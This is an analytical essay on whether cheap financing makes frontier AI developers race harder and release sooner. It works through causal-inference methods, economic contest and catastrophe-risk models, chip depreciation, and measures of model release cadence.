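# Does cheap capital make AI developers race harder? How the causal effect could be measured

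## The hypothesis and the problem of cause and effect

The capital-accelerant hypothesis is that easier financing itself makes frontier AI developers compete harder than they otherwise would. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Financing conditions are the price and quantity of outside money a company can raise by selling shares or borrowing. Competition intensity, or racing for short, is how much caution, profit or time developers give up to stay ahead of rivals, for example by releasing a model earlier than planned or giving outside evaluators fewer weeks to test it first. The name is a label of convenience, but many people believe that plentiful investment makes the leading companies build faster, release sooner and test less.

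The hypothesis is a counterfactual claim that AI developers in a given year, with the same technology and the same beliefs about it, would have moved more slowly if money had been scarcer. Holding beliefs fixed matters most, because AI companies have raised more money and released models faster over the same years, and both trends can be explained without any effect of finance. The models got much better, so investors wanted a share and developers wanted to be first. The hypothesis is that cheap capital sped developers up beyond that.

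The hypothesis that cheap capital makes AI developers race harder goes beyond the claim that money speeds up progress. More money buys more computing power, which would improve models faster even if a developer had no rivals. Cheap capital might intensify racing by keeping more rivals in the field, or because investors who paid a high price for their shares press for growth to match. It could also reduce the pressure to race. A company with a year's cash left has good reason to ship early, because a new model brings in revenue and helps with the next funding round, so scarce capital could shorten testing even as it shrinks training runs. Faster development also does not always mean greater danger. In the formal model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, more resources per firm always bring forward the arrival of AGI (artificial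 general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board), but whether they raise or lower the risk of catastrophe depends on the size of the market.

How much cheap capital could matter to a developer depends on where its money comes from. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are hyperscalers, very large cloud and internet companies that have paid for much of their building out of profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such profits and relied on venture capital and corporate partners, some of which are also their suppliers. Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, along with venture firms such as Spark Capital and Sequoia (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Neoclouds,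 newer companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing power, borrow heavily to build, and lately the hyperscalers have done so too. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow, the cash left over after running costs and investment, turned negative in 2026 for most American hyperscalers. The bank also counts more than $4 trillion of AI commitments that do not appear on big technology companies' books, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

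### Would a fall in investment slow AI?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes the most exact case for "yes". It uses the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. This is the length of software task, counted in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making the models, also grew exponentially. In the paper's model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments, and their growth eventually settles at a fixed multiple of the growth in that experimental compute. Once it does, halving the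 growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon.

Using OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues estimate that agents able to do a month-long task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. They tested the theory on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in compute. After giving each family and benchmark its own baseline, they found that a single slope explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation. This test is fairly thin, and they do not regard it as decisive. Their model also assumes that AI systems cannot speed up research without more compute. If they can, a shortage of money would matter much less.

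The writer Benjamin Todd and a reader debated the same question in the comments under one of his essays. The reader argued that AI progress depends on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field, and that a bust would end both. By contrast, the reader said, a crash would have done little to the iPhone, because in 2017 Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way to invest. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI capabilities a lot, but doubted that a crash in share prices would necessarily cause one. He argued that hyperscalers' revenues do not vary much with the business cycle, so they could keep building while their shares fell. He added that past investment has already paid for much of the coming growth in compute, so a cut might take a couple of years to have an effect, and by then new advances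 might have revived investment. The reader found the point about delay persuasive and stopped fearing a downward spiral.

Todd also conceded that the argument from steady revenues had looked stronger when the essay was new, before capital spending took up so much of the hyperscalers' revenue and so much of the building was financed with debt. The central bank's cash-flow finding weakens the argument further.

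Anton Leicht's *Bubble Politics*, written after the release of GPT-5, is more firmly on the doubters' side. Leicht expects a burst to fall hardest on shallow, hype-driven investments. Many of these bet on incompatible futures, such as a few countries serving the whole world's AI from giant data centres and every country building its own, so they cannot all succeed. The big developers depend least on any one of these scenarios, and funders have committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. But Leicht grants that the developers' access to compute "would get pinched" and that they would lose some talent, which is part of the other side's claim. The two sides disagree largely about how much the developers would lose and for how long.

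Croucher's reason for calm is that the technology can thrive while many of its financiers fail, as telecom networks did after the boom of the late 1990s, though a long crash could cut off funding to promising startups as well as speculative ones. A stranger possibility came up in the discussion of *We're not prepared for an AI market crash*. If companies stop training, the price of compute falls sharply while the chips stay usable for three years or more, and the remaining researchers, free of pressure to ship products, may look for new and more efficient designs. On that view, a crash changes the direction of research and might not slow it. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) considers who would be ahead after an American bust and identifies China as the beneficiary.

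Sources also disagree about whether money is the limit at all. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that it is unlikely to be, at least in the near term, and uses Anthropic as a test case. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips for Anthropic to lease, and about $15.2 billion more for data centres to house them. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from the neoclouds Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital, not compute, as the emerging bottleneck, with a bill approaching $7 trillion by 2030. Both could be right, because Anthropic borrowed with help from two much richer suppliers. Google backs part of the data-centre rent, and the chip company Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the chip debt. The largest guaranteed portion pays 5.75 percent, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which is also last in line for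 repayment, pays 8.5 percent. A borrower without such guarantees faces a rate closer to 8.5 percent, or cannot get a loan.

Nearly all of this argument concerns the pace of progress. A developer that can afford only half the compute will probably progress more slowly, but it may race just as hard with what it has. Learning about racing requires comparing what developers did when money was easy to raise with what they did when it was hard to raise, and that comparison is difficult to interpret.

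### Why the correlation is hard to read

Capability expectations, meaning beliefs about how able and how profitable AI will soon be, influence both investors and developers. By May 2026, on Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, roughly five times its level at the turn of the year. Growth like that makes lenders readier to lend and gives rivals a new reason to hurry, whatever their own loans cost. Statisticians call such a common cause a confounder, because it affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so makes them correlate. This confounder is large. According to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year and kept valuations high through a war and surging energy prices.

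Causation may also run the other way, because racing creates demand for money. Anthropic announced its plan to spend $50 billion on American computing infrastructure in November 2025, and much of the debt that Epoch AI traced came together in the months after. The lenders relied on the company's promise to lease the equipment, so the decision to expand came before the loans. (Anthropic may have made the plan because it expected the money to be available, in which case the order of events is misleading.) The expected pace of the race also affects share prices, and can move them in opposite directions for different companies. On 14 September 2026, amid talk of a slowdown in AI, Nvidia fell more than 3 percent while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) describes investors beginning to separate companies that need endless AI spending from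 companies that could profit by cutting it.

The remaining difficulty is that funding and valuations can themselves raise expectations. People read investment as a sign of what insiders know. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists capital investment as a signal of the industry's belief in near-term progress, but warns that markets can be irrational. Investment can also look like demand. Nvidia owns shares in AI companies and lends to them, and they buy Nvidia's chips. NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) calls this arrangement circular, and the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that such financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. Leicht describes the same loop in a downturn, when talk of a bubble is enough to hurt public opinion, then political support, then spending.

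A diagram of these relationships has four boxes: expectations, financing, racing, and outside shocks to financing, such as a central bank's response to the price of oil. The hypothesis is the arrow from financing to racing. Other arrows run from expectations to both financing and racing, from racing back to financing, and from financing to expectations. Outside shocks have a single arrow, to financing, and no arrows run into them from the other boxes. A correlation between financing and racing reflects the combined effect of every path between them.

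### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how badly this can mislead. Let R be racing, F financing and E expectations, each measured from its average, and leave out the two return arrows for now:

R = bF + gE + u

F = dE + z

The true effect of financing on racing is b. Expectations about AI, E, affect racing with strength g and financing with strength d. Changes in financing that have nothing to do with AI are z, and everything else that affects racing is u. E, z and u are unrelated to one another. Suppose that b = 0.2, g = d = 1, the variance of E is 4 and the variance of z is 1. Expectations about AI then account for four fifths of the variance in financing, which seems plausible given AFP's account of the stock market.

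A simple regression of R on F finds the straight line that best predicts racing from financing. Its slope is the covariance of the two (how far they move together) divided by the variance of F:

Var(F) = d²Var(E) + Var(z) = 4 + 1 = 5

Cov(R, F) = bVar(F) + gdVar(E) = 1 + 4 = 5

Slope = 5 / 5 = 1.0

The estimated slope is five times the true effect. If money has no effect, so that b = 0, the covariance is still 4 and the slope is 0.8. Data on a thousand developers would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

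Including a measure of expectations in the regression would give the correct estimate, 0.2, if the measure were perfect. But surveys and forecasts are noisy. If half the variance of the measure is noise, the estimate is about 0.87, hardly better than the estimate without expectations.

Using z works better. Suppose that a researcher can observe changes in financing that come from outside AI, and asks how racing moves with those changes alone:

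Cov(R, z) / Cov(F, z) = bVar(z) / Var(z) = b = 0.2

Expectations have dropped out of the estimate because z is unrelated to them. But the estimate is less precise, since it uses only the fifth of the variation in financing that comes from z, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to study.

The same method works when racing causes developers to raise money. Suppose expectations play no role, money has no effect on racing, and each unit of racing leads a developer to raise half a unit of money, so that F = 0.5R + z. If R has a variance of 4, the simple regression gives 2 / 2 = 1.0, as before, even though the hypothesis is false. The ratio using z correctly gives zero.

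If financing also raises expectations, the ratio using z measures the total effect of financing, including the part that comes through expectations. For example, if each unit of financing in the first set of numbers also adds 0.1 to expectations, the ratio becomes 0.3, which is the direct effect of 0.2 plus 0.1 through higher expectations. The strict counterfactual, which holds expectations fixed, is still 0.2. But a government that wants to know what would happen if credit tightened would need the 0.3, since expectations would fall too. Separating the two effects requires at least a good separate measure of expectations.

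### Finding a z in the world

Researchers look first for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. For AI, the standard candidate is a central bank raising interest rates because oil prices have risen, which makes new data-centre loans more expensive.

An instrument, like z in the example, is a source of variation that changes financing and affects competition only through financing. The requirement that it affect competition in no other way is called the exclusion restriction. The rate rise could serve as an instrument if it affected AI developers only by making loans more expensive. The restriction fails if the rate rise also makes businesses cut their spending on AI software, and developers slow down for lack of customers. In the arithmetic above, if each unit of z also changed racing by 0.1 through customers'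 spending, the ratio would be 0.3 when the true effect was 0.2. A researcher could not detect this error from the ratio, and so has to defend the restriction by argument.

The sell-off of November 2026 shows how hard that defence can be. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 10 percent in a week, and money for AI became harder to raise. But NPR traces the fall to the Federal Reserve's return to raising rates, the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, and an election won by a party that had promised tougher AI regulation and fewer data centres. A developer expecting new rules might change its plans even if its loans cost the same.

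An event study compares prices or behaviour just before and just after a dated event, as with the share prices of Nvidia and the hyperscalers on 14 September. The method works well for share prices, which react within minutes, so a short window excludes most other news. It works much less well for behaviour, which changes more slowly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that the time between starting a project and deploying the product lengthens as the required compute grows. Anthropic's chip lenders are also releasing their money in about sixteen stages over more than a year. A window of a few weeks would therefore show no effect of money on training even if the effect were large, while a window of two years would include many other influences.

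Difference-in-differences compares the change in an exposed group with the change in an unexposed group over the same period. For AI, one might compare how much developers that rely on borrowing slow their releases after credit tightens with how much developers funded by profits slow theirs. Suppose the time between new models rises from four months to six for the borrowers and from four to five for the others. The estimated effect is one extra month between models, assuming both groups would have changed by the same amount without the credit squeeze. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general disappointment with AI, cancels out.

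This comparison can underestimate the effect because the two groups are racing each other. If the profit-rich developers slowed to five months only because their rivals had slowed down, then the squeeze slowed the borrowers by two months, and the comparison subtracts half of that effect.

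## What economic models of a race predict

Economists usually model such a race as a contest in which every competitor pays for its effort, but its chance of winning depends only on its effort relative to its rivals'. Even the simplest contest model shows why growth in compute, the most obvious sign of racing, is not enough to tell whether cheap capital is the cause.

### A contest for a fixed prize

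Suppose that n developers compete for a prize V, the profits from leading the AI market. Each buys an amount of compute x at a cost of c per unit, and its share of the prize equals its share of all the compute bought. If its rivals together buy Y, its profit is

Profit = Vx/(x + Y) − cx

One more unit of compute adds VY/(x + Y)² to the developer's winnings and costs c, so the developer keeps buying until the two are equal. If all n developers are alike, Y = (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

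x* = (n − 1)V/(n²c)

With three developers and a prize of $900 billion, each spends $200 billion, wins $300 billion and makes a profit of $100 billion. They would divide the prize the same way if each spent a tenth as much, but then any of them could gain by spending more.

A 10 percent fall in the cost of capital, c, raises compute, x*, by 11 percent, and so does an 11 percent rise in the expected value of winning, V. A researcher who sees only that compute rose therefore cannot tell which of the two caused it.

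Each developer's dollar spending does not depend on the price of compute. Multiplying x* by c gives (n − 1)V/n², which does not contain c. When compute gets cheaper, each developer buys more of it and spends the same amount. In this model, dollar spending can rise only if the prize grows or the number of rivals changes.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) makes a similar inference with a much richer model. It starts from the capital spending of five large companies, which was $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, and works out what the companies must believe to spend that much. In the model, AI productivity has occasional sudden booms, and the spending implies that one boom would multiply it by about 2.7. If some of the spending happened because money became easier to get, that figure is too high.

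The result that dollar spending does not depend on c also assumes a prize of fixed size. If better AI instead attracts more customers, so that doubling the industry's compute enlarges the prize by 15 percent, a 10 percent fall in c raises dollar spending by about 3 percent. Spending is still a better guide to developers' hopes than compute is, but it now also varies with c.

Racing can also be measured in the contest model as the profit developers sacrifice to compete. Together, n developers spend (n − 1)/n of the prize, or two thirds when there are three, whatever chips cost. Cheap capital therefore gives them all more compute without making them give up a larger share of the prize. It can intensify racing in this sense only through something the basic contest leaves out, such as limits on funding or the arrival of new rivals.

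### Funding limits and new rivals

Many developers cannot raise as much as they would like. If investors will not fund a developer's compute purchases up to x*, a slightly lower interest rate does not change how much it buys, because it is already buying all it can. If it can raise more money, it spends all of it on compute until it reaches x*. A developer that has not reached its borrowing limit adjusts its purchases when the interest rate changes, but not when its credit line grows.

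A larger prize does not directly raise spending by a developer at its borrowing limit either. The developer can spend more only if investors also see the larger prize and lend more.

*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) treats AI firms as normally limited by how much funding they can get. In its model, adapted from one of people competing through education, firms invest as much as they can in training their AI under a wide range of assumptions. The paper points to Google, which had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026. But this comparison shows only that Google had reached the limit of its own cash. If it could easily borrow the other $20 billion, it had not reached the limit of its funding.

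Easier funding for one developer can lead a rival to race harder, even if the rival's finances have not changed. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of $400 billion, and each would like to spend $100 billion. If the poorer one can raise only $25 billion, the richer one's best choice is to spend $75 billion, because that gives it a comfortable lead. If the poorer one can raise and spend $64 billion, the richer one increases its spending to $96 billion.

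With three evenly matched developers, the response reverses, and when one spends a little more, the other two spend slightly less. So if a credit squeeze makes developers that borrow cut their spending, developers funded by profits may spend more when there are three or more rivals. Comparing the two groups would then overstate the effect of the squeeze.

Cheap capital can also add rivals. Suppose that each developer must pay a fixed cost K to compete at all, for staff, data and early research. A developer that enters earns V/n² before paying K, so new ones keep arriving until V/n² = K, which gives

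n = √(V/K)

A prize of $900 billion and a fixed cost of $100 billion leave room for three developers. If easier financing cuts the fixed cost to $56 billion, a fourth can enter. Each developer then spends less on compute ($169 billion instead of $200 billion), but their total spending rises from $600 billion to $675 billion. The number of developers is proportional to the square root of 1/K, so K must fall by three quarters for the number to double. The unit cost c does not affect the number, because competing developers spend whatever they save on chips on more compute.

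Economic models disagree about whether adding rivals makes a race more reckless. In Polborn (2025), players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. All players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels can last. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. A later model by Polborn and two colleagues reaches the opposite conclusion about adding firms, so the effect of entry on caution depends on details of the model that nobody has yet measured.

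### How much interest rates matter

The cost c is the cost of owning compute for a year. A company that buys chips pays interest on the money (or gives up what the money could have earned elsewhere), and the chips lose value. If chips lose 25 percent of their value a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, a $40,000 chip costs $12,000 a year to own, or 30 percent of its price. At 7 percent interest, it costs 32 percent.

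Since desired compute is proportional to 1/c, the rise from 5 to 7 percent cuts it by about 6 percent. A rise from 7 to 15 percent, the sort of change a risky borrower might face in a panic, takes the yearly cost from 32 to 40 percent of the price and cuts desired compute by 20 percent. These numbers are illustrations, and they leave out electricity and staff, which would make interest a still smaller part of the total. The faster chips lose value, the less interest matters:

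| Chips' yearly loss of value | Fall in desired compute when interest rises from 5% to 7% | Fall when interest rises from 7% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (about a five-year life) | 7% | 23% |
| 25% | 6% | 20% |
| 50% (about a two-year life) | 4% | 12% |

How long AI chips last is in dispute. Large technology companies spread the cost of their computing equipment over five or six years in their accounts. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who estimated that heavily used chips last one or two years, or three at most. It also notes that Nvidia's GB200, introduced in 2024, runs trained models four to five times faster than the H100 from two years earlier, so a company still using the H100 pays about five times as much for each unit of output.

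The evidence about physical failure is weak because it rests on one anonymous assessment. There is better evidence about obsolescence, though old chips can keep earning money as long as buyers cannot get enough new ones.

The paper calls the gap between the chips' accounting lives and their real ones a "capital subsidy". A company that buys $30 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years reports an expense of $5 billion a year, instead of $10 billion over three years. The higher reported profit helps it raise money on good terms and charge customers less. The subsidy disappears if investors see through the accounts. Otherwise, long accounting lives are a form of cheap capital that would not show up in interest rates.

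Trained models lose their value much faster than chips. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked every model version sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The typical frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily, and its market grew so fast that a version still on sale after a year typically earned about as much as before, despite its smaller share. Even so, a developer that might lose half its share in three months has a strong reason to hurry at any plausible interest rate.

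Interest rates affect the present value of the prize as well as the cost of chips. A profit of $100 that arrives in ten years is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5 percent and $51 at 7 percent, a fall of 17 percent. For profits that far off, this effect is nearly three times as large as the effect through chips. For profits three years away, the fall is only 5 to 6 percent. Developers who expect very powerful AI within a few years should therefore respond less to interest rates than those who expect it later, even if they borrow from the same lenders.

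### Can cheap money create its own justification?

The basic contest assumes that developers buy all their compute at once and never go bankrupt. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, drops both assumptions. In its model, firms compete over time for a few dominant positions and pay for investment partly with debt and partly with stakes in one another. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds that firms invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices bring in fewer extra sales.

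The 1.5 compares investment in a race with the efficient level, so it doesn't measure the effect of cheap money. Firms would invest too much in a contest even if they paid for everything out of profits. Financing matters more for when firms invest and how the race ends. Firms use debt and circular deals to commit money early and get a head start, which makes a bust more likely. In a bust, they have to sell specialised equipment at low prices, and the more debt there is, the larger the losses.

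In a version of the model in the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026*, the sector's total surplus (revenue minus investment and debt payments) shrinks as firms commit more capital. The surplus can become negative if AI's productivity is half what firms expected and some financing is withdrawn.

Debt might also directly make firms more aggressive. *The AI investment race* cites a 1986 paper by James Brander and Tracy Lewis on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they put in. Shareholders of an indebted company keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. That gives the company a reason to expand more boldly than a debt-free rival would. This is one of the clearest theoretical arguments for the capital-accelerant hypothesis, but it concerns the amount of debt a company carries, and a company that raises the same money by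 selling shares has no such incentive.

Zhang and colleagues conclude instead that the race produces too little investment in new models. A developer that releases a better model takes business from rivals, which benefits the developer but not society as a whole. But customers also get value they do not pay for, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business taken from rivals is worth only three quarters of that value. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Rungcharoenkitkul studies the whole build-out, including data centres, while Zhang and colleagues study model versions and count the benefit to customers. Their calculation does not include any danger from the models.

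Caballero (2026), in *Speculative-Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, offers a reason why high valuations might be self-fulfilling. The model covers a whole economy. Its key variable is Tobin's q, the market value of capital divided by what it would cost to replace, and the capital stock grows at the rate

ψ ln q − δ

where δ is the rate at which capital wears out and ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuations. Suppose that investors become optimistic and q jumps. Companies build more, and AI begins to do work that people did before. Income shifts from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. The extra saving eventually lowers interest rates, and lower rates justify the high valuations that started the process.

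The same economy can go into reverse if investors lose confidence, even without bad news about the technology. Valuations fall and companies stop building, which makes the future poorer, as the pessimists expected.

In Caballero's model, interest rates stay high early in the boom and fall sharply only later, so high rates alongside heavy investment are not evidence that financing is unimportant. Wider borrowing spreads, or chips that become obsolete faster, may have little effect until they pass a threshold beyond which the high-investment outcome is no longer possible. A two-point rise in interest always reduces compute by a few percent in the simple contest, but in Caballero's model it could have almost no effect or end the boom.

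If AI is productive enough, though, the low-investment outcome disappears, and a change in sentiment can no longer return the economy to it. Caballero presents this as a possibility, not a description of current markets. The model has no rival developers, so it can explain an investment boom but not a race.

### Speed and the risk of catastrophe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, models a race in which each firm divides a fixed amount of resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety slows the firm down but lowers the risk of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Whether extra resources raise or lower the risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

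Below that number, AGI has a positive expected value for the firms, and those with more money can afford to be both faster and safer. Above it, the expected value is negative but the firms race anyway, and extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

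In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts money from safety to speed. So if cheap capital gives more to a few existing developers, AGI comes sooner and may be safer, but if it pays for new developers, the race becomes more dangerous. The model has no interest rate, and its firms always use everything they have, so it applies best to developers at their funding limit.

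Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the incentive to hurry. Each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, before a lab will accept it. For one of N competing labs, the hurdle is

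Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The N in front of r appears because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it adds. With three labs, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. An industry that set one pace for everybody would accept a month's delay for 0.25 percent.

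In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts. Under a common rule they take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs, which Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets κ so that the labs race at that speed, and the exercise then shows how large the competitive incentive must be to explain such a race. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle falls to 1.7 percent and the contest for the prize explains less of the danger.

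If expensive money makes labs discount the future more heavily, the formula contradicts the capital-accelerant hypothesis, because a higher r raises the hurdle and makes labs race harder. Raising the yearly discount rate from 3 to 5 percent lifts the hurdle from about 8.3 to 8.8 percent a month, which speeds up the race slightly. At a yearly rate of 15 percent, the hurdle would be about 11.3 percent a month, above the 10.6 percent at which four labs in Gan's model already put all their available compute into the race. But compute grows at a fixed rate in this model whatever money costs, so the model cannot show expensive money slowing labs down.

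Adding labs has a much larger effect than changing the discount rate. The hurdle is 5.0 percent with two labs, 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four, and the share of compute that each lab puts into capability research rises from 11 to 50 to 95 percent. These figures assume that, at a given pace, adding a lab doesn't change the industry's total danger. If each new lab brings its own danger, each lab may slow down as the number of labs grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

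Gan also works out what happens if one of the three labs nearly stops its capability research. The other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. A credit squeeze that severely constrained a single developer might have a similarly limited effect on the rest.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let firms watch and respond to each other, which Gan's labs cannot do. Two firms choose their speed at every moment. Safety research advances steadily at a speed g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race from the edge of safety:

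- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research for good.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between them, the same firms with the same technology might race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do, so their pace could change suddenly without any financial cause.

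A higher discount rate favours racing in this model too, because the worst risks come later in a race and impatient firms care less about them. However, if the danger is constant once firms pass the safety threshold, the discount rate does not move the cutoffs. A longer gap between building an AI model internally and deploying it also makes restraint harder, since a firm can gain a larger lead before its rival notices. Firms pay nothing for development in this model, so again cheap capital cannot speed it up.

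### Predictions that data could check

The simple contest model predicts a different pattern for each way money might matter. The last row of the table shows the rival explanation, in which money does not change and developers just expect a bigger prize.

| What changes | Compute per developer | Dollar spending per developer | Number of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower interest, developers below their funding limits | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
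| More money for developers at their limits | Up | Up | Unchanged |
| Lower fixed cost of entry | Down | Down | Up |
| A bigger prize | Up | Up | Up |

Real events will combine effects from different rows, because a fall in interest rates also makes entry cheaper and raises the present value of the prize. Comparing spending across developers helps more than comparing totals. If funding limits drive spending, a credit squeeze should reduce it at developers that depend on outside money, while a small change in interest rates with no change in the supply of loans should affect them very little. If hopes for the prize drive spending, developers with large profits should cut back too, even though they could still afford to build.

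The cost of capital may also move compute and haste in opposite directions. When capital becomes more expensive, the contest model predicts that developers will buy less compute, while the models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh predict that they will become more impatient. If training compute grew more slowly and testing windows shortened after capital became more expensive, that would mean cheap capital speeds up AI progress while making developers less reckless.

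Speed and caution can also increase together, as they can for a small group of well-funded firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Gan finds a similar pattern when every lab has to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent. The labs also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute by taking compute from customers, yet the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent.

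Competition can even increase spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models an AI provider and the firms that build on it. Competition gives those firms a reason to invest more in safety, but it also lowers the profits that pay for the investment. Outside money could make up for the lost profits, and easier financing would then be followed by more safety work as well as faster releases. A researcher couldn't tell from release dates alone whether developers had sped up by shortening tests or by spending more.

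## Measuring how hard AI developers compete

Nobody publishes a figure for how hard AI developers are racing, so researchers testing these predictions have to infer it from what the companies do in public. Most people look at how often developers release models, how much compute they use to train them, or how long they let outside evaluators test them before release. Money could change all of these, but so could better tools or a new product strategy. A good measure of racing would change when developers hurry, but not when they just get better at their work. It would also change soon enough for a researcher to connect the change with a particular funding event.

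### Release cadence

Release cadence is the time between a developer's successive major models. Companies announce their releases, so the dates are rarely in doubt. R&D World (2026) reports that the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first months of 2026. The magazine credits these figures to "one tracker" without naming it, so readers cannot check which models were counted. This is a serious omission because other counts differ on how much developers have sped up, and on which developers have.

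Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, explains how the count works. It covers 67 flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers between March 2023 and July 2026, leaves out image and video models, and treats models launched on the same day as one release. These are the average gaps in days:

| Year | All seven developers together | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | not given | not given |
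| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 |
| 2026, to July | 8 | 35 | 29 |

The industry-wide gap between releases can shrink even if no developer gets faster. If four developers each release a model every 56 days, a new one appears every 14 days on average. If three more join them at the same pace, one appears every 8 days. Segreto attributes much of the industry trend to this effect. Cheap capital may have helped the newcomers enter, but that wouldn't mean it made any developer release models faster.

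The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic do not have this problem, and both companies roughly halved their gaps in 2025. But Segreto thinks the latest shortening came partly from developers releasing improvements in smaller instalments instead of saving them for an annual flagship. A company can make that change only once, and can do so without working any faster.

SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) uses a stricter definition of a release, leaving out point releases and minor updates. In the year to June 2026 it counts six releases by Anthropic, five by OpenAI, four by Google, two by DeepSeek and none by Meta. Anthropic's six releases average one every 61 days, about twice the gap that Segreto finds for Anthropic in 2026, partly because SwiftAlerts looks back over a full year. On this count only Anthropic and OpenAI are steadily accelerating. DeepSeek keeps a constant pace,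 and Google held level through 2025 before a burst of releases in the second quarter of 2026. Segreto, by contrast, finds that Google slowed down in the same half-year, with longer gaps between releases.

The venture investor Tunguz (2026), in *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, finds no acceleration. Tunguz counts every model from the major developers in the catalogue of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. These developers have released about 20 models a month since November 2025, with a flat trend. Only a few of the models advanced the frontier much. Gains of at least three points on Artificial Analysis's capability index came about three and a half months apart.

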